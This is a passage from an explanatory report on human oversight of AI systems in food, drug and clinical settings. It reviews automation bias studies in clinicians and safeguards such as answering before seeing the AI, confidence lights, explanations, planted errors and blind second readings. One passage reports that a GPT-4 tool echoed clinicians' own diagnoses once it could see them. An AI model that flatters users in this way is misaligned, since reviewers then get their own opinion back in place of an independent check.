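New cases need a separate test because the AI's error rate was measured on old ones. A company can record which sites, products and patient groups its developers used to train and test the system, and send anything else to a person. The drug manufacturer in the Pharmaceutical Online column now requires a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at a new site. A rule like this would have caught the packaging site, which the quality team missed while checking the ratings one by one, but it catches only the kinds of novelty that somebody thought to record.

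Finally, when approving and refusing carry very different harms, the company can let the AI do one alone and require a person for the other. For example, software that checks food labels might stop the printer whenever an ingredient is missing, but never release a changed label by itself. A wrong stop loses some production time, while a wrong release could put someone in hospital. Refusing is not always safer, though, since a patient whose blood pressure renewal is stuck in a queue may run out of tablets.

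These tests are rougher than the formula, but a company can apply them before it has good estimates of e, d and f. They can conflict. A new yoghurt flavour makes the sales forecast less reliable, but a bad first order costs little and is easy to notice, so the forecast may need only a quick look. A reprinted label for an old recipe is familiar, but a mistake on it could be serious.

### Named people in product safety

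Product safety rules often make a qualified person responsible for the whole process and let the company decide who checks each item. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015) requires most food manufacturers to have a "preventive controls qualified individual". This person, who can be an outside consultant, must have recognised training or equivalent job experience in designing and running a food safety system.

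Under the text in force in June 2026, this person must prepare the company's written food safety plan or oversee its preparation. They must also review monitoring records or oversee their review, normally within seven working days. The company must reanalyse the plan at least every three years, and sooner if it learns of a new hazard or finds that a control does not work. These duties are a form of systemic oversight and apply whether an employee or an AI does the monitoring. A review within seven working days is soon enough to find a pattern of faulty records, but it may come after a customer has eaten the yoghurt.

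For medicines, the EU is preparing a more specific text, *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicine inspectorates, put it out for comment in July 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. EMA expected a final version by the end of 2026, but on 4 November it was still a draft.

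The draft covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. For these uses it allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes language models. That exclusion may not last, because the consultation showed support for allowing generative AI and EMA held its workshop to look for safeguards that might make this possible.

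Under the draft, an expert in the manufacturing process must be responsible for describing what the AI is for and setting the standard it has to meet. That standard must be at least as high as the performance of the process the AI replaces, so a manufacturer has to measure how well people do the job now. Manufacturers should also watch for changes in the incoming data and consider having the system label very uncertain cases "undecided".

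The most useful provision concerns manufacturers that test an AI less thoroughly because a person makes the decision. They would have to write down the person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". In critical uses, someone might have to check every output. The monitoring requirement partly closes the loophole that Green describes, because a manufacturer could not justify weaker testing by pointing to a reviewer whose performance it had never measured. The draft does not mention catch rates or false-overturn rates, but a manufacturer could monitor both by putting cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue.

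### Allergen labels and recalls

Suppose a company makes a hazelnut yoghurt and an AI drafts the label. If the label leaves out the hazelnuts, the harm may be irreversible, and the company may learn of the error only when a customer has an allergic reaction. Where allergens are a hazard, US food manufacturers must have procedures to make sure that labels are correct. They do not have to validate those procedures with scientific evidence that they work, so a company could introduce an AI label checker without such evidence.

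The tests suggest a person should approve the label before printing whenever the recipe, supplier or packaging changes. For an exact reprint, the software can compare the new file with the approved one, and a second human review would add little. The reviewer needs the current recipe and the supplier's ingredient list, since an AI-written label can look complete and still be wrong. The AI can stop a print run by itself if it finds a mismatch, because a person can restart the run within minutes.

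Recall decisions are harder to divide between an AI and a person. An unnecessary recall wastes food and can damage a brand, and the company cannot make customers forget it. Waiting too long can injure people, and each hour of delay may injure more. Recalls are also rare and differ from one another, so a company will have few past cases to test an AI's judgement on and little reason to trust a high confidence score.

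Part of the decision is reversible. An AI that finds a cluster of complaints about one batch could block further shipments of that batch without waiting for approval, then trace which shops received it. If the complaints have another cause, the company can release the stock after losing a few hours of sales. A person should decide whether to announce the recall, after checking the complaints, the laboratory results and how much of the batch customers have already bought.

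US rules require a written recall plan for food with a hazard that needs a preventive control. The plan must assign responsibility for notifying the businesses that received the food, warning the public where appropriate, checking that the recall worked and disposing of the product. The company chooses who does each job. It should also have someone with authority to announce a recall available at night and at weekends, because blocking shipments doesn't protect customers who have already bought the yoghurt.

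## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong advice

Sending a case to a person does little good if the person agrees with whatever the AI recommends. In the formula for review, automation bias appears as a low catch rate (d). Suppose the AI recommends renewing a blood pressure prescription, but the patient's record contains a kidney result that should stop the renewal. The physician checking the recommendation has the authority to refuse it and might well have noticed the result when working alone. Several things make noticing it less likely when the recommendation is already on the screen.

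### How a reviewer comes to agree

The recommendation gives the physician an answer to start from. *Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers measure how far advice moves people with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − own first answer) / (advice − own first answer)

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate counted for almost as much as their own earlier one.

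A shift of this kind can change a patient's treatment. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. If a pathologist would have estimated 20 percent alone, but the AI estimates 40 and the pathologist weighs both equally, the final estimate is 30 percent. The laboratory then tests a sample that may contain too little tumour DNA, which may give a false negative. In about 7 percent of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert whose estimate had been on the correct side of the threshold moved it to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was.

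The AI still made the experts more accurate overall, and it may not have caused all of the 7 percent. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and the experts did not repeat the task without AI. Giving an adviser's independent view half the weight is also often sensible. It becomes a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

Advice also affects where people look. A physician who starts from "renew" may look for signs that renewal is fine and stop after finding a few. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), so a narrower search can help, though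 it is a disadvantage when the cancer is outside the flagged areas.

An AI's good record makes people less watchful. After several hundred correct renewals, the physician has sound reasons to expect the next one to be correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure, they resolved only 1 of 11. With so few defects, these rates are imprecise, but the extra caution seems to have worn off very quickly. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcomes of the previous round did not correct this overconfidence.

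As the AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, professional mammogram readers missed cancers when 1 percent of cases had cancer, though they found the same cancers when half of the cases did. Checking renewals differs from reading mammograms, but a physician looking for one bad recommendation in a hundred is doing a similar kind of search. If the effect carries over, it is another reason for d to fall as the AI improves.

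Finally, agreeing is less work than disagreeing. Approving the renewal takes one click, while refusing it means opening the laboratory results, deciding what to do instead and perhaps phoning the patient. This difference matters more under time pressure or when pay and quotas reward speed. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for each image, the experts relied more on the AI. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one no more often than without the limit, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, so the effect may depend on the task.

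### Following a wrong alert and missing what the AI missed

A reviewer makes a *commission error* by acting on wrong advice, as when a physician renews a prescription because the AI wrongly recommended it. A reviewer makes an *omission error* by overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when a physician misses a dangerous combination of drugs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people made both kinds of error with older automated systems in fields such as aviation.

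In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how often radiologists make commission errors. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias and gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

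| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that experts relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided answers. The sizes of the drops in the table are a poor guide to practice, though, because the radiologists were not using a real AI, the error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

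*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of error with a real AI product. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice while a camera tracked their eyes. They worked alone the first time and with the AI six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI had missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

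For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They also looked at these images slightly less actively with AI, fixing their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. But when the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers did better with it than alone, correctly clearing 39 percent of those cases instead of 21 percent.

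One possible explanation is the score that the AI attached to each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. The AI also marked areas on it, but gave them scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. When readers had that information, two of them marked a suspicious area. Low scores may have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have found suspicious. The readers had also seen every case before, which might have helped them clear the healthy women but is unlikely to have made them miss more cancers.

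Missing alerts caused the harm in this study. A false alarm shows the reader where to check, but an unflagged cancer has no mark to draw the reader's attention. The researchers advise companies to set their systems to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. However, adding marks slows reading. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

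### Physicians trained to use AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025, published in NEJM AI in 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, which might be expected to protect them from these problems. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

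The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and planted errors in the recommendations they received for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

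The physicians whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If performance on those cases was the same in both groups, the unadjusted figures imply that wrong advice lowered the score by about 23 points and the share of correct diagnoses by about 29 points in the cases where it appeared. The harm to those who read the advice may have been greater, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Haste is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the physicians had more than 12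 minutes per case.

Sánchez points out that all the physicians in the trial had received the training and might have done even worse without it, so the trial does not show that the training was useless.

### Is it the machine, or just wrong advice?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A mistaken referral letter or a confident colleague can also lead a physician to the wrong diagnosis. If they are right, the harm that Qazi and colleagues measured came from misinformation and had little to do with automation.

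The trial cannot separate the two explanations because both groups had AI advice. To do that, researchers would need to give physicians identical wrong advice and tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. The difference between those groups would show the effect of the AI label. A third group with no advice would show how many of the errors physicians would have made anyway.

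Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already made most of this comparison in *Do as AI say* (2021) when Qazi and colleagues ran their trial. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from "CHEST-AI" and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. The instructions described both sources as performing on a par with experts.

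Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the label made no significant difference. Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for advice that people see for the first time.

The experiment had no group without advice, so some of those physicians may have been wrong twice because the X-rays were hard. It also tested only the label, since the physicians had no experience with CHEST-AI, whereas a physician who has approved AI renewals for a year has seen the AI be right thousands of times. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared AI and human labels again, but only with correct advice. No one seems to have run the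 full comparison with a language model's advice yet.

AI and human advice reach physicians differently, even if both mislead people equally. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, while an AI can present its answer first. An AI can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of consultations, which no single colleague could do. Being equally misled by both kinds of advice would therefore change the explanation for physicians' errors more than it would reduce the risk from AI.

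The X-ray experiment also shows that distrust may not protect reviewers from wrong advice. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their diagnoses just as much. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a similar gap in a pilot study, mostly of nurses. The participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average, yet accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study of dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall. A hospital that asks its staff whether they trust the AI will therefore learn little about how often they follow its wrong advice.

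### Second readers and the AI's marks

Some reviewers treat an AI more sceptically than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious areas first. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case and could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomly assigned whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which it was.

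The AI found about as many cancers as the first radiologists but raised more false alarms. Its specificity was 71.5 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the radiologists. The second readers could not fully make up for this. Their final decisions were right for 80.8 percent of breasts when the AI had read first and 85.0 percent when a radiologist had.

The result changes when one compares first reads that were equally right or equally wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were then about twice as high after an AI read as after a human one (odds ratio 2.14, 95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15), mainly because the second readers removed the AI's false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, and no correct marks made by a radiologist. In the formula, this means a higher d for the AI's errors but also a higher f for at least some of its correct outputs.

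Knowing who had read first made some difference to the radiologists. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1 percent of examinations when they knew and 13.6 percent when they did not. But bias against AI cannot explain six of the 13 dismissed cancers, because the second readers in those cases did not know that the marks were the AI's.

Some of the AI's errors may have been easier to see. Second readers corrected 63 percent of its false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21 percent of those about benign masses. The analysis accounts for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was. The radiologists had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures beforehand, and nearly four in ten of the women had cancer. Second readers might be less alert in ordinary screening, where fewer than one in a hundred women have cancer.

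### When outcomes contradict the AI

A reviewer who accepts wrong advice might still learn from what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

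The labels were meaningless because recovery rates were the same in both groups. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
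| Share treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from 44 percent of patients labelled "low sensitivity". In the second, they came to believe that a useless drug worked. Physicians who had a more favourable view of AI, or who thought this AI more reliable, were not measurably more likely to treat according to the labels. Vinas and colleagues checked this only in the first experiment.

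Following the labels also limited what the physicians could learn. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Only six or seven went untreated, which made it hard to notice that patients recovered just as often without the drug. The results of the physician's own choices therefore seemed to confirm the AI's label.

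Too little evidence cannot be the whole explanation, though. The same physician left about 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, which allowed a fair comparison with the 11 or so who got the drug. Physicians still rated the drug 47 out of 100 for this group.

Deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at first, because the disease was unfamiliar, nobody had said whether the AI was experimental, and physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug, since a physician can follow a protocol and still notice that it isn't working.

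The experiments did not include a classification by human experts for comparison, so they cannot show how much the AI label contributed. An earlier version by the same team suggests that it may not have contributed much. Internet volunteers in that version made the same mistakes even though the instructions did not explicitly present the classification as AI-based.

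## Ways to guard against automation bias, and how they did in trials

Physicians in the drug experiments were still influenced by the AI's meaningless labels even when they saw whether patients recovered. Hospitals and companies therefore cannot count on reviewers to correct themselves. Researchers have tested ways of changing how reviewers work. Ideally, a safeguard raises the catch rate (d) without changing the false-overturn rate (f). If it only makes reviewers more suspicious of everything, both rates rise and overall accuracy may not improve.

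### Answering before seeing the AI

*Cognitive forcing* means making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This should weaken anchoring, because the reviewer has to examine the case without seeing the AI's answer first. Some researchers use the term more broadly, for any step that interrupts quick acceptance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants, who had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals. In one version, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

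The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. On those questions, participants followed it 48 percent of the time with the forcing steps, and 64 percent when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The forcing steps also raised the share of those questions they answered correctly from 8 to 27 percent, but people with no AI answered 49 percent correctly. Across all questions, the forcing steps made no difference to accuracy, probably because participants also followed fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, a side effect noted in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best.

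Forcing steps do not always reduce reliance on wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering before seeing the AI's answer helps when a medical AI breaks down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI that had supposedly been 96 percent accurate in testing. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer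 and could change their own.

The AI's accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first block of ten recordings to 60 percent, 50 percent and finally 0 percent. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5 percent in the first block to 58.3 percent in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in that block, so these figures are also the catch rates, and random guessing would have given 50 percent.

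Among the participants who answered first, accuracy before they saw the AI's answer did not fall measurably over the four blocks, so they had not become worse at hearing murmurs. In the last block, they were more accurate before seeing the AI's answer than after, so some of them gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that this has to do with confidence. As the AI got worse, participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. People who believe an AI is 96 percent accurate, and keep disagreeing with it, may conclude that they are the ones making mistakes.

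Few participants noticed the decline. Six of the 48 (12.5 percent) said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5 percent) said so when asked directly about changes in the system.

The gap between the groups in the last block is uncertain because each group had only 24 people. The published spread of scores implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

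Schlicker and colleagues point out other limits. More than a third of the participants were still in training, although experience made no measurable difference to the results. Participants worked in a quiet room, on one part of a diagnosis, with no patient to examine. The researchers expect tiredness and time pressure to make oversight harder in a real clinic. The AI always declined quickly and in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtle or come and go. Because the mismatched pictures appeared in the same block as the AI's total failure, nobody can tell which of the two caused the results in that block.

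They also offer two definitions of successful oversight. The first requires the physician and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the physician alone. The participants failed to meet the first while the AI was working well, scoring 81.5 percent against its 90 percent, and failed to meet the second once it began to malfunction. The first is easy to meet when the AI performs badly, so a hospital that wants its physicians to guard against malfunctions should use the second, which requires measuring how well they do without the AI.

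### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared consulting an AI before and after making a diagnosis, using an AI that worked well throughout. Their 70 clinicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. One group began with an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4. The other first wrote down their own answers using ordinary references, then pasted them into the AI and could revise them. In both groups, the software could also list where the clinician and the AI agreed or disagreed and comment on each diagnosis.

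Clinicians scored 75 percent on average without AI, 82 percent when they went first and 85 percent when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87 percent. The three-point difference between the two orders may be due to chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. But the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient.

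Neither trial found an overall benefit from answering first. With the AI's advice, people's accuracy fell below the unaided level in the heart-sound experiment and rose above it in Everett and colleagues' trial. The main reason for the difference is probably the quality of the advice. Being anchored to an AI that scores 87 percent usually helps someone who would score 75 percent alone. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI fails. Their clinicians also received reasons they could question, while the heart-sound participants saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal".

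The order also affected the AI's answers. The software had instructions to analyse each case independently, but in the second group it had access to the clinician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3 percent when the AI had. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a clinician who asks for a second opinion this way may partly get their own opinion back. This could not happen in the heart-sound experiment, because the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance. A hospital can prevent it by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and hiding the result until the clinician has finished.

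Assessing a case before consulting the AI did not fully protect clinicians from bad advice. After they consulted it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Letting the clinician go first may also preserve skills that would fade if the AI always went first. It leaves a record of what the clinician would have decided alone, which a hospital needs to apply the second definition of successful oversight. Patients may prefer it too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of AI in diagnosis disappeared when the physician in the story looked at the AI's output only after making an independent assessment. Their willingness to follow the physician's advice depended less on how the physician used the AI.

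### Warnings about individual cases

A general reminder that AI makes mistakes does not help a physician decide which of the day's 500 renewals to check closely. Warnings about particular cases could, by letting the physician focus on those most likely to be wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who ran the earlier trial of physicians with AI training, tested behavioral nudges in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence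 interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases.

The rating was an average from three language models. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three rated recommendations that came from the same model. The light was green only if the average confidence was 100 percent, red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, and orange in between.

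The light can err by showing green for a wrong recommendation, which gives the physician another reason to accept it. This could happen when the three models share a blind spot, which is plausible because their developers train them on similar material. The trial may have understated how often this happens, because a model may spot an error that a researcher added to a text more easily than one that several models would make themselves. The 7.6 points are an average over all cases, so they do not show how physicians did when the light misled them. The sources in the skin disease study and the unmarked cancers in the British mammography study suggest that false reassurance can do a lot of damage.

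An imperfect light can still be useful. In an invented example with no orange lights, suppose that a physician catches 30 percent of the AI's errors without a light, 80 percent of those with a red light and 10 percent of those with a green one. The light then raises the overall catch rate if it turns red for more than about 29 percent of the errors.

The light can also be red when the recommendation is right. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 percent, a recommendation rated 88 percent gets a red light even though it is probably correct. A physician may then change a good recommendation, which raises f, or learn to ignore red lights. Before using such a system, a hospital should count how often each colour appears on right and wrong recommendations, using errors the AI made itself.

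### When explanations help and when they only persuade

An explanation should help a reviewer find an error if checking it is easier than solving the case. A physician who reads "Renew, because kidney function was normal on 3 March" can look up the laboratory result in seconds. "Renew, because the patient is stable on this treatment" sounds just as reasonable but gives them nothing to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* describes this as a choice between costs and benefits. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance in the paper's five studies (731 people in total) only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

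The format of an AI's explanation can make a large difference to diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI. The others received GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group given little or no explanation.

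| What the radiologists saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation was correct, except for the list, where they show how often radiologists chose the top diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians evaluate the AI's advice. That is true compared with the list, which may have seemed so complete that radiologists stopped looking for other possibilities. But radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those with hardly any explanation. Part of their advantage over that group may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in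 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it did not. The researchers still found an advantage after adjusting for this statistically, but not when they considered only cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format.

The radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94 percent) as when it was correct (91 percent). They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves, in which case the faulty reasoning did no harm. But the figures suggest that they were not checking each step.

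An AI's sources can both inform and mislead the same reader. In the skin disease study, Chanda and colleagues found that the AI was right on 93 percent of questions where most of the physicians who rated its sources thought at least one supported the answer, and on 66 percent of the others. So relying on the sources was generally sensible. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 percent otherwise. But they also trusted sources that seemed to support a wrong answer.

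An explanation can also win trust without improving decisions. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 physicians an AI's reasoning about lung disease as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The physicians trusted and liked the highlighted text most, but they were no more accurate with it. Their accuracy averaged more than 95 percent, though, which left little room for any format to help. A company choosing between explanations should test how many planted errors people catch with each one, since the one they prefer may only be the most persuasive.

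### Planting errors in the queue

When errors are rare, an organisation can deliberately add some. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard have to take more training.

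Laboratory experiments suggest that planted cases also help people find real targets. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters among similar ones. The researchers added displays that always contained a target, and pointed it out afterwards. In one experiment with 32 students, this raised the share of real targets they found (d in the formula) from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no measurable rise in false alarms (f).

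But the benefit did not carry over to targets that the researchers never planted. When students searched for both T and O and all the planted targets were Ts, they found more real Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking in a related experiment may explain why: students looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often, and did not inspect more letters overall. A physician who keeps finding planted kidney results may likewise get better at noticing kidney results but not dangerous drug combinations. The planted errors should therefore resemble the AI's real ones and change as those do.

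Becker and colleagues propose the same approach for mammography, with known cancers mixed into the day's images. Checking AI recommendations is less visual than finding letters, so the size of the effect could be quite different. In a prescription queue, the organisation would plant a recommendation to renew in a fictitious record with a clear reason to refuse, and make sure the prescription could never reach a pharmacy. It would also need to plant some correct recommendations to measure f, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

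Planted errors give a fairly quick estimate of d. If a physician catches 35 of 50, the catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. But the estimate may overstate how well the physician catches the AI's own errors if the planted ones are more obvious.

### Blind second readings and random audits

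In a blind second reading, another person decides the same case without seeing the AI's output or the first person's decision. If the two disagree, a third person or a discussion settles the case (*arbitration*). This should reveal errors that the first reader accepted, because the second reader has no recommendation to anchor to. Double reading in breast screening is not always blind, since the second reader may see the first reader's marks, as in the study by Sossavi and colleagues.

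Independence matters because arbitration only happens when people disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, notes that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers do not make the same ones. If two tired physicians both overlook the kidney result, they will agree to renew. Becker and colleagues say that laboratory evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher helps people find rare targets.

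An AI can replace one of the two readers, as in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, where AI and one radiologist together found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The number of independent readings by radiologists halved, but Sossavi and colleagues report that arbitration rose by 38 percent. In another evaluation they describe, total human reading fell by 41 percent and arbitration rose by 11 percent. Using AI this way saves time, but part of the saving is lost because someone has to settle the extra disagreements.

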